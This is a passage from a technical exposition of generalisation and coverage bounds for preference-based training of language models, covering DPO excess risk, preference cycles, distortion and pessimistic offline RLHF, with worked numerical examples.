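Language models give every response a positive probability, so the weights are finite, but they can be large. If the current policy is 1% more likely to produce each token of two 500-token responses, the pair's weight is about 21,000. With $\Lambda B = 10$ and 60,000 pairs, the first term is then above 3,000. Ackermann and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to raise the weights to a power below 1. A power of 0.1 reduces the same weight to 2.7 but introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. Their corrected reward models led to better policies than standard RLHF in experiments on summarisation and chat, but a bound this large cannot explain the gain.

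### Can uniform bounds explain large networks?

Every bound so far limits the gap for all predictors in a class at once. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) raised a well-known objection to this approach in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training set perfectly. A class that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum. The same architectures generalise well when the labels are real, but a bound for the whole architecture has the same capacity term in both cases. An adapter with 4.2 million parameters trained on 60,000 pairs has 70 parameters per label, so the objection plausibly applies to preference training too.

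Defenders of uniform bounds reply that the relevant class is smaller than the set of all functions the architecture can represent. Fitting random labels usually takes larger weights or leaves smaller margins, so a bound that depends on $\Lambda/\gamma$ can be larger for random labels than for real ones. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) reported such a difference. This argument works well for the linear reward models above. Chittepu and colleagues suggest extending their result to neural networks by replacing $\Lambda$ with a corresponding complexity measure, but the standard measure is enormous because it contains the product over layers of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. With 32 layers and a factor of 1.5 each, the product is about 430,000.

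Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) extended this objection in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. In their experiments, weights moved further from their starting point as the training set size $n$ grew, so several norm-based bounds increased while the test error fell. They also constructed problems in which a uniform bound fails even when it covers only the predictors that gradient descent is likely to produce.

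Their linear example carries over easily to preferences. Each difference vector is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, so a positive score is correct. Each vector is the sum of a small component $a$ shared by all pairs and a random unit vector $\xi_i$ in six million dimensions. Suppose there are 60,000 training pairs and $a^2 = 0.5/60{,}000$. One gradient step from zero makes $w$ proportional to the sum of the training vectors. If $w$ equals that sum, the score difference on a new pair is 0.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the predictor is almost always right.

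If we reverse every $\xi_i$ and leave the rest of each training pair unchanged, the new sample is still typical, because $\xi_i$ and $-\xi_i$ are equally likely. But $w$ contains each original $\xi_i$, which now contributes $-1$ to the score difference. The total is about $-0.5$, so the predictor is wrong on almost every pair. A two-sided uniform bound must cover this combination of predictor and sample, so it must allow a gap close to 1. The norm-based reply does not help, because the margin term on the original sample is about 1.6.

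The failure is one-sided, because the reversed sample gives a high measured error when the true error is low. Users worry about the opposite case. A one-sided bound that covered only the predictors gradient descent produces here would be small, because all of them are accurate. But restricting the bound to those predictors requires already knowing that they are accurate, which is what the bound was supposed to establish.

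## Finite-sample bounds on the DPO loss

The bounds of the previous section compare a learned predictor with the best one in its class. DPO has a further source of error, because even the best predictor in its class can have a higher expected loss than $L^*$, the lowest that any predictor could reach. Wills and colleagues bound the total excess risk of a DPO policy with four terms, which account for the size of the network, the structure of the preferences, the capacity of the class and the randomness of the sample.

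### DPO as a classifier of triples

The proof treats DPO as logistic classification. The input is a triple $(x,y,y')$ of a prompt and two responses, and the label $a$ is $+1$ if the rater prefers $y$ and $-1$ if the rater prefers $y'$. The policy's prediction $f_\pi(x,y,y')$ is the implicit reward of $y$ minus that of $y'$, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-a f_\pi})$, which is the DPO loss in another notation. If $\eta(x,y,y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$, the log-odds $f^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ minimises the expected loss. An unrestricted predictor could match $f^*$ on every triple, but DPO sometimes cannot, because it must give each response to a prompt a single implicit reward and predict the difference.

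The coefficient $\beta$ converts log-ratios into scores. When raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. To match them at $\beta=0.1$, the policy must raise the ratio of the probability of $y$ to that of $y'$ by a factor of about 4,800 (8.5 nats). At $\beta=0.5$, the required factor is 5.4.

Wills and colleagues use a ReLU network to assign a score $s_\theta(x,y)$ and define the policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{s_\theta/\beta}$ divided by its sum over all responses. The sum cancels in $f_\pi$, so $\beta$ does not appear in the bound. Changing $\beta$ changes the policy that corresponds to a given score but not the classification problem. A real language model has no separate score network and must produce the log-ratios from its own weights, which restricts the scores it can produce.

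The theorem also assumes that every score is clipped to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, because McDiarmid's inequality requires a bounded loss. For $\tau=2$, the largest possible loss, $M=\log(1+e^{2\tau})$, is about 4.0, and every predicted preference probability lies between 1.8% and 98.2%.

### The four terms

Suppose that the $n$ pairs are independent, that the two responses to each prompt come independently from the same distribution, and that no preference is unanimous. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the clipped loss on the sample. Theorem 12 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

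$$L(f_{\hat\theta}) - L^* \;\le\; C\Big(\frac{1}{H_0^2N_0^2}\Big)^{2\alpha/d_{\mathrm{in}}} + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I(f^*) + 8\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S_\tau) + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If training stops short of the minimum by $\varepsilon$, add $\varepsilon$ to the right-hand side.

The first term is the network's approximation error. $H_0$ and $N_0$ set the network's depth and width, $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the input dimension, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smoothly the target score varies. The term falls as the network grows, but extremely slowly in high dimensions. Halving it requires $H_0N_0$ to grow by a factor of $2^{d_{\mathrm{in}}/(4\alpha)}$. Even with $\alpha = 1$, this factor is 5.7 for a 10-dimensional input and $2^{1024}$ for an embedding with 4,096 coordinates. The constant $C$ also depends on the dimension, and the theorem gives no value for it. The term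 therefore shows that a large enough network can represent the target, but it gives no useful estimate of how large an actual network must be.

The second term, the triangle-curl $\mathcal I(f^*)$ divided by 24, is the part that comes from the preferences themselves.

In the third term, $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S_\tau)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the clipped scores, which measures how closely they can fit random signs. The loss gap in either direction is at most four times this complexity plus a confidence term. The proof applies this bound twice, once to the learned predictor and once to the best predictor in the class. The second application is looser than necessary because the best predictor does not depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality bounds its loss gap without a complexity term, so the coefficient of $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal S_\tau)$ can be reduced from 8 to 4.

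Even with the factor of 8, the complexity term is moderate for a small class. For a linear score on frozen features, with norms that keep the score between $-2$ and 2, the term is at most 0.065 nats when $n=60{,}000$. A network large enough to fit random signs on all the responses has a complexity of 2 after clipping, which makes the term 16 nats. The bound is vacuous for such a network because a clipped predictor's loss cannot exceed 4.0.

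With $\tau=2$, 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the confidence term is about 0.045 nats, and it grows with the clipping threshold $\tau$. The theorem requires $\tau$ to be at least as large as the target score, so that clipping never moves a score away from its target, but a developer does not know the target in advance. If some response beats the typical alternative 99.9% of the time, $\tau$ must be at least about 6.9, which raises the confidence term to 0.15 nats.

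The untrained reference policy has a loss of 0.693 on every pair. With InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate, its excess risk is between about 0.25 nats, if the disagreement is spread evenly, and 0.32 nats, if it all comes from evenly split pairs. For the linear score, the capacity and confidence terms add up to 0.11 nats, so if the other two terms are small, the bound guarantees that training has reduced the loss.

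### Triangle-curl

Take any three responses A, B and C to one prompt and add the score differences around the triangle:

$$[s(A)-s(B)] + [s(B)-s(C)] + [s(C)-s(A)] = 0.$$

Each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to zero for every score function, however large the network that computes it. The true log-odds need not behave this way. Their sum around a triangle is

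$$(\operatorname{curl} f^*)(y_1,y_2,y_3) = f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1),$$

and the triangle-curl $\mathcal I(f^*)$ is the average of its square over prompts and three independently drawn responses.

The triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If the model holds, $f^*(y,y')$ is a difference of scores, so its sum around any three responses telescopes to zero. Conversely, let $s(y)=f^*(y,y_0)$ for any fixed response $y_0$. If the sum around $y$, $y'$ and $y_0$ is zero, then $f^*(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$, which is the Bradley–Terry form.

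When no score fits exactly, the closest one in mean square is $s^*(x,y)$, the average log-odds of $y$ against a randomly drawn opponent. This is the target score in the first term of the bound. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the same kind of least-squares projection to define scores for comparing language models when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

The factor of 1/24 comes from the residual, the part of $f^*$ that $s^*$ does not explain. The residual averages to zero over either of its two responses, so the cross terms vanish when the triangle sum is squared and averaged. Three equal terms remain, which makes $\mathcal I(f^*)$ three times the mean squared residual. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so a prediction that misses the log-odds by $r$ raises the expected loss by at most $r^2/8$. Averaged over pairs, the increase is therefore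 at most $\frac{1}{8} \cdot \frac{1}{3}\,\mathcal I(f^*) = \mathcal I(f^*)/24$.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and that each response in the data is equally likely to be A, B or C. Each log-odds is 0.847, so the sum around the triangle is $\pm 2.54$, depending on the direction, and its square is 6.46. Three random draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the sum is zero when any two are the same. The triangle-curl is therefore about $6.46 \times 2/9 \approx 1.44$, and its term in the bound is 0.060 nats.

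The excess risk can be computed exactly here. By symmetry and convexity, the best score function gives all three responses the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss on a pair of different responses is 0.082 nats higher than if it predicted 70%. Two thirds of the drawn pairs consist of different responses, so the excess risk is about 0.055 nats, close to the bound. Neither a larger network nor more data would reduce this excess risk, because no other scores give a lower expected loss.

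Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. The earlier population that prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 72% has a triangle sum of 0.31. If the three responses are drawn uniformly, the structural term is below 0.001 nats. A score function can still rank all three correctly, so the misfit does not reduce accuracy.

Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound: if all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between $\rho$ and $1-\rho$, the excess risk is at least $\rho^2\mathcal I(f^*)/6$. This shows that the obstruction is real, but the constant is small. With $\tau=2$, $\rho$ can be at most 0.018, and the guaranteed excess risk in the 0.7 cycle is 0.00008 nats, about 700 times less than the true value. Much of the slack comes from one step that replaces $\rho(1-\rho)$ with $\rho^2$. Without it, the guarantee would be 0.004 nats.

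### From logistic loss to accuracy

The calibration inequality turns a bound on loss into one on accuracy. If $A(f)$ is the expected share of pairs that $f$ predicts correctly, with half credit for ties, and $A^*$ is the highest possible share, then

$$A^* - A(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{L(f)-L^*}.$$

The result is standard in classification theory and has a short proof. Let $q=\sigma(f)$ be the predicted probability on a pair. Choosing the wrong response lowers expected accuracy by $|2\eta-1|$, which is at most $2|\eta-q|$ because $q$ and $\eta$ then lie on opposite sides of one half. Pinsker's inequality bounds $|\eta-q|$ by the square root of half the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions. This divergence equals the excess loss on the pair. Averaging over pairs with Jensen's inequality completes the proof.

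For preference data, converting the loss bound into an accuracy bound weakens it greatly. The confidence term of 0.045 nats alone allows an accuracy shortfall of 30 percentage points, before any capacity term is added. Given InstructGPT's agreement rate, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, so random guessing falls short by only 23 to 34 points. Adding the linear score's 0.065 nats raises the permitted shortfall to 47 points, which makes the bound useless for accuracy even though it was informative about the loss. Reducing the confidence term's contribution to 5 points would take about 76 million pairs.

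The square-root bound is nearly tight when preferences are weak. Suppose raters prefer one response 55% of the time on every pair, and a predictor gives that response a probability just under 50%. Its excess risk is about 0.005 nats and it loses 10 points of accuracy, almost the maximum the inequality allows. When preferences are clearer, a stronger bound holds. If raters prefer one response 84% of the time on every pair, each wrong choice adds at least 0.25 nats of excess loss on that pair, so the accuracy shortfall is at most 2.7 times the excess risk. An excess risk of 0.045 nats then allows a shortfall of at most 12 points.

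The inequality also requires excess risk to be measured relative to $L^*$, not to the best predictor in a restricted class. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) shows why with near-synonyms. Suppose that raters always prefer one of two nearly identical responses, but every predictor in the class gives them scores that differ by at most 0.01. A predictor that scores the wrong response 0.01 higher has a loss only 0.01 nats above the best in the class. Applying the square root to 0.01 would suggest a shortfall of at most 14 points, but this predictor is always wrong and the best in the class is always right. Its excess risk relative to $L^*$ is about 0.70 nats, at which the inequality correctly allows for a predictor that is always wrong. Mohri and Zhong argue that training must therefore enforce a margin between scores, and they propose a smaller margin for responses with similar meanings.

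Similarly, in the 0.7 cycle, the scores with the lowest logistic loss are all equal, so they are right half the time. Ranking A above B above C gets two of the three comparisons right and reaches 57% accuracy on pairs of different responses, but its loss is higher if the score differences are large. Minimising the loss over score functions is therefore a different goal from maximising accuracy when preferences cycle.

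Accuracy means contextual preference accuracy, so a pair counts as correct if training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, even if both have become less likely. Even a policy that predicts preferences perfectly may still give the preferred response the lower probability. Suppose that raters prefer $y$ 70% of the time, but the reference policy gives $y'$ a log-probability 20 nats higher. At 0.5 nats per token, 40 extra tokens in $y$ are enough to produce this gap. With $\beta=0.1$, the perfect DPO policy shifts the log-ratio by 8.5 nats towards $y$, so the pair counts as correct even though $y'$ is still about 100,000 times as likely as $y$.

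### Preferences pooled from many people

Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If equal groups rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Pooling consistent rankings cannot produce a stronger symmetric cycle, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. The 0.7 cycle therefore requires some raters whose individual judgements cycle, perhaps because they weigh different qualities in different comparisons. For a cycle with preferences of two thirds, the structural term is 0.040 nats and the true excess risk is 0.038 nats.

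Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, start from such a cycle and ask how the reward model's features affect it. They split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, which is the information lost when the features do not distinguish two responses, and an agreement cost, which is the remaining misfit between a scalar reward and the preferences as they appear through those features. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing cycles that coarser features average out. A version of the result holds for DPO.

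If each representation refines the previous one, the lowest possible loss never rises, because a reward model need not use the added detail. So for the best attainable loss, the decomposition does not establish Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one. In the 0.7 cycle, the minimum is 0.055 nats at every level, all of it embedding loss when the features merge the three responses and all of it agreement cost when they separate them. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Cycles alone cannot explain that pattern if the representations are nested, so imperfect fitting is a likely contributor.

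Their lower bound is more informative than the one from triangle-curl. It weights each squared triangle sum by how uncertain the three preferences are, and gives 0.017 nats for the 0.7 cycle. But it applies only to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the preferences they approximate.

The Bradley–Terry model can also hold because of how a developer collects data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that it holds, with score $\log(p_+/p_-)$, whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. A developer who pairs a strong model's outputs with a weak model's, and labels every strong output as the winner, therefore has no structural error. But the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which may not be what people value. Such pairs also fall outside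 Theorem 12, which assumes that both responses come from the same distribution.

For other data, the paper shows that minimising the logistic loss finds the Bradley–Terry preferences closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often the data compare each pair. The fit can therefore be poor on pairs that are rarely compared. In the 0.7 cycle, if the data draw C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, nearly all comparisons between different responses involve C. The fitted scores closely match the preferences for B over C and for C over A, so they imply that people prefer B to A about 84% of the time, when in fact 70% prefer A. The structural term is still only 0.00016 nats, because the data almost never compare A with B. If a policy mostly produces A and B, however, this error affects most comparisons between its different responses.

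A policy can fit the preference data perfectly and still give users less value than another policy would. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor $\kappa$ that sets how reliably the user picks the better response. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy can achieve to the average utility of the learned policy.

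In one of their constructions, with $\kappa=5$, about 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response, while the other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for every other response. These shares are chosen so that each response in a pair is preferred half the time. The triangle-curl is zero and equal scores fit perfectly, but A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other response. With one comparison per user, no method can identify A from the data. The sigmoid flattens at large utility differences, so the strength of the minority's preference is only partly reflected in the comparisons.

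For $\kappa=5$, this argument shows that no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.53. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons, achieves that value. For RLHF without a KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of 6.4. DPO has the same guarantee in their setting, where a policy can be any distribution over responses.

A KL constraint can make RLHF much worse. In one example, almost all comparisons involve a response C, so the fitted scores are accurate for comparisons with C but put A and B in the wrong order. The reference policy almost never produces C, and the constraint prevents the trained policy from shifting towards it. The trained policy therefore chooses B over A, although A's average utility is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with $\kappa$.

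## From reward error to policy value: how well the data cover the policy

Bounds on logistic loss and accuracy apply to averages over the responses in the preference data. Policy training then moves probability towards responses that the reward model scores highly, which may be rare in the data. Because rare responses contribute little to the average, a reward model can be badly wrong about them and still have a low loss. A bound on the value of a policy must therefore include a coverage coefficient.

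### Change of measure

Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of responses in the data, and let $e=\hat r-r^*$ be the error of the learned reward. The average error over the policy's responses equals an average over the data in which each response has the weight $\pi/\mu$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the weight and the error gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|e|\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]}.$$

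The $\chi^2$ divergence is the variance of the ratio $\pi/\mu$ under the data. It is zero when the policy and the data have the same distribution.

Suppose that 99% of the responses in the data have a true and a learned reward of 0, and the other 1% have a true reward of $-1$ and a learned reward of 1. The root-mean-square error is 0.2. On new pairs the reward model looks almost perfect, with an excess risk of 0.009 nats and an accuracy less than one percentage point below the maximum. If the reference policy has the same distribution as the data, RLHF with $\beta=0.2$ raises the share of the rare responses from 1% to 60%, and the average error rises to 1.2. Here $1+\chi^2$ is about 36, so the inequality bounds the average error by $6.0\times0.2=1.2$. The bound is nearly tight because RLHF has moved probability to the responses on which the reward model is wrong.

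To turn reward error into suboptimality, let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the KL-penalised objective with the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ the best one with the true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward, and the KL terms cancel,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r^*-\hat r]+\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r^*].$$

The loss is thus at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the learned one. In the example, the underrating is almost zero, the overrating is 1.2 and the actual loss is 1.02. Overrating is the greater danger because training favours responses with high learned rewards, including those that are high by mistake. Comparisons cannot identify a constant added to every score for a prompt, but this does not affect the bound because the constant cancels between the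 two expectations.

The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest value of $\pi/\mu$ over all responses. It is never smaller than $1+\chi^2$, which is the average of the ratio over the policy's own responses. In the example the largest ratio is 60, and using it loosens the bound on the error from 1.2 to 1.5. Long responses make the ratio much larger. If a policy is 5% more likely than the data to produce each token of a 500-token response, the ratio for that response is about 40 billion.

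The reward error on the data can also be large even when the logistic loss is small. If the true and predicted score differences lie between $-4$ and 4, the excess loss on a pair is at least 0.009 times the squared error of the predicted difference. For a linear score clipped at $\tau=2$, the capacity and confidence terms allowed an excess loss of 0.11 nats, so the root-mean-square error could be as high as 3.5, before any coverage factor.

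### Linear rewards and the data covariance

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, avoid density ratios by assuming that the true reward is linear in known features, $r^*(x,y)=w^*\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Let $\psi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, with $\|w^*\|\le\Lambda$ and $\|\psi_i\|\le B$ as before. The data covariance is

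$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i\psi_i^\top,\qquad \|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat w-w^*)\cdot\psi_i\big)^2.$$

The squared error in this norm is simply the mean squared error of the score differences on the training pairs. An error in a direction that the pairs rarely test counts for little. For the maximum-likelihood estimate, which minimises the logistic loss, the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$ is

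$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma\;\le\;\frac{C}{g}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad g=\frac{1}{2+e^{\Lambda B}+e^{-\Lambda B}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. The proof compares two forces. Label noise gives the loss a slope of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ at the true weights, and the curvature of the loss, which is at least $g$, limits how far this slope can pull the estimate away. If the pairs leave some directions untested, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the analysis adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix at the cost of an extra $\lambda\Lambda^2$ under a square root.

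The factor $g$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest allowed score difference. It is 0.105 for $\Lambda B=2$ and 0.018 for $\Lambda B=4$, so raising $\Lambda B$ from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 35. With $C=1$, $\Lambda B=2$ and 60,000 pairs, the bound on the error is 0.4 for 100 features and 2.5 for 4,096, while the largest possible error is 4.

A policy's expected reward depends on its average features. Let $u_\pi$ be this average minus a fixed baseline vector $v$. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the error in the policy's value relative to the baseline:

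$$|(\hat w-w^*)\cdot u_\pi|\;\le\;\|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma\;\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},\qquad \|u\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

The last factor is the feature version of a coverage coefficient. It is large when the policy's average features point in a direction that few comparisons test. The baseline $v$ matters because comparisons measure only differences between responses. If two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, comparing them gives no information about the first coordinate, and with $v=0$ the coefficient is infinite. Setting $v$ to one response's features removes the shared coordinate and reduces the coefficient to at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

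The same analysis applies to rankings of more than two responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did, gives a bound in which $n$ is the number of rankings and $\Sigma$ is an average over all their pairs. Extra responses per prompt can therefore improve coverage. Fitting the likelihood of the full ranking gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples than splitting it into pairs.

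### When the greedy policy fails

A small error in the covariance norm does not ensure a good policy. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, there is one prompt and four possible responses. After we drop a coordinate that is zero for all four, their features and rewards are:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

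The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C. The many comparisons of A with B give an accurate estimate of the second weight, which is 0.1. Only the comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight, which is $-1$. B wins that comparison with probability 27%, and if it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the bound on its norm allows. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, then chooses A and loses 1.0 in reward compared with D.

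Increasing $n$ does not help, because there is still only one comparison between B and C. The expected loss stays near 0.27 for large $n$, and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. Yet with 10,000 comparisons, the faulty weight adds at most 0.03 to the root-mean-square error on the training pairs.

### What pessimism subtracts

The pessimistic policy maximises a lower confidence bound on its value instead of the estimate. If $f$ is the bound on $\|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma$, the pessimistic value is

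$$\widehat V(\pi)=\hat w\cdot u_\pi-f\,\|u_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The second term is the largest overestimate still consistent with the data. With C as the baseline and 10,000 comparisons, the method subtracts nothing from C, about $f$ from D, and about $100f$ from A and B. More comparisons of A with B reduce the penalty on D but not on A. Whenever the confidence set contains the true weights, the lower bound for A is at most its true value, $-0.9$. The lower bound for C is exactly 0, so the policy never chooses A.

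D appears in no comparison, so its density ratio is infinite. Its feature coverage coefficient is still close to 1, because A and B differ by exactly the feature that separates D from C. Feature coverage therefore allows generalisation to unseen responses, provided that the reward is linear in the features.

The guarantee follows from splitting the loss into three parts. For the best policy $\pi^*$ and the pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$, with $V$ the true expected reward relative to the baseline,

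$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\widehat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\widehat V(\pi^*)-\widehat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\widehat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\widehat V$, and the last is at most zero because $\widehat V$ is a lower bound. The remaining bracket is at most $2f\,\|u_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Pessimism therefore removes the overrating term, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$, not the learned policy. The same argument holds with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the learned policy has a value close to or above that of every policy that the data cover well. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the order $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the coverage coefficient in the worst case.

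This protection also makes the policy choose C over D, which is better by only 0.1, until $f$ falls below about 0.1. With the constant $C=1$ in the formula for $f$, $\Lambda B=2$ and 95% confidence, that takes about 45,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. As the number of comparisons grew, the error in the covariance norm and the pessimistic policy's loss both shrank, but the greedy policy's loss did not vanish.

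The method is hard to apply to a network whose features change during training. For rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, the paper's bound contains a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows. As a practical substitute, the paper suggests InstructGPT's KL penalty for moving away from the original policy. But the KL divergence can be small even when the density ratio is huge. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that had probability $e^{-40}$ under the original policy, the KL divergence is only about 3.7 nats, although the response has become $2\times10^{16}$ times more likely. A $\chi^2$ penalty would be far larger.

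### General reward classes and coverage of one policy

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the pessimistic approach to any class of bounded reward functions. Its algorithm keeps every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set. To cancel the unidentified constant, it measures each policy's reward relative to a baseline distribution of responses, $\nu$.

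The logarithm of a bracketing number replaces the dimension $d$. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total over the two possible labels. The bracketing number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets needed to contain every preference model in the class. It acts like the number of predictors in a union bound, with nearly identical predictors counted once. For $d$ linear features, $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ is of order $d\ln(\Lambda B/\varepsilon)$.

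Coverage also takes a more general form. Let $e_r=r^*-r$ be the error of a candidate reward $r$. For a target policy $\pi$, the coefficient is

$$C_\pi=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\nu}\,[e_r(x,y)-e_r(x,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\,\big[(e_r(x,y_1)-e_r(x,y_2))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

It asks how badly a reward in the class can misjudge the target policy relative to its error on the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the target's by at most

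$$\frac{C_\pi}{g}\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln\big(N(1/n)/\delta\big)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant and $g$ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. If $\nu$ is the distribution of one of the two responses in the data, $C_\pi$ is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between the target and the other response's distribution. It can be much smaller when the class is restricted. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues recover the earlier result up to logarithms. If the target is the baseline itself, $C_\pi$ is zero, so whenever the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline.

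This guarantee needs the data to cover only one policy, which may be the best one. A method without pessimism also needs a bound on how much the reward model overrates the learned policy. Since that policy isn't known in advance, the usual proofs require coverage of every policy that training might produce. A dataset of an expert's good answers can cover the expert's policy but not the policies that exploit errors in the reward model.

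Even with single-policy coverage, a neural network has too many parameters for the bound to be informative. With $n = 60{,}000$ pairs, an adapter with 4.2 million parameters has a log bracketing number of roughly 46 million, counting about $\ln n$ per parameter. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and $c=C_\pi=1$, the bound is about 260, although the loss cannot exceed 2. Finding a policy that maximises the worst case is also computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues propose a version that turns the confidence set into a penalty.

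Coverage of each token cannot replace coverage of whole responses. Zhan and colleagues construct problems with $H$ steps in which the target policy takes any action at most $C$ times as often as the data do, while the ratio for the whole sequence is $C^H$. They prove that per-step coverage is not enough when labels compare whole sequences, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. For $C=2$, there is a problem on which every method has a loss above a fixed constant, however many pairs it has. Observing a reward at every step would make such problems easier, but one label on a pair of complete responses does not show which tokens led to it.

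### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Most developers use neither pessimistic method. *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, compares the coverage that DPO and KL-penalised RLHF require when the responses in the data come from the reference policy. Global coverage bounds the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy and response. This includes policies that always give the same response, so every possible response must have a reference probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. Local coverage requires a bound on the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

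Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, and never C. Let $\beta=0.1$ and let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy. A second policy multiplies the probabilities of A and B under $\pi^*$ by $e^{-0.1}$ and gives the remaining 9.5% to C. The ratio of A to B is unchanged, so this policy predicts every comparison in the data as well as $\pi^*$ does and has the same minimal DPO loss. Even if we fix the additive constant that comparisons can't determine, its implicit rewards for A and B are off by only 0.01. But since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)=0$, its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and its objective is $-\infty$. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for IPO, a related method with a squared loss.

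A real language model gives every response a positive probability, so the objective stays finite. If the reference probability of C is $10^{-20}$, C adds about 4.2 nats to the divergence and lowers the objective by 0.42. A low true reward for C would lower it further. The result shows that some minimiser of the DPO loss behaves badly, but it does not show that gradient descent from the reference policy will find that minimiser. It also explains how DPO can fit the data while probability moves to responses outside the pairs, as in the earlier numerical example.

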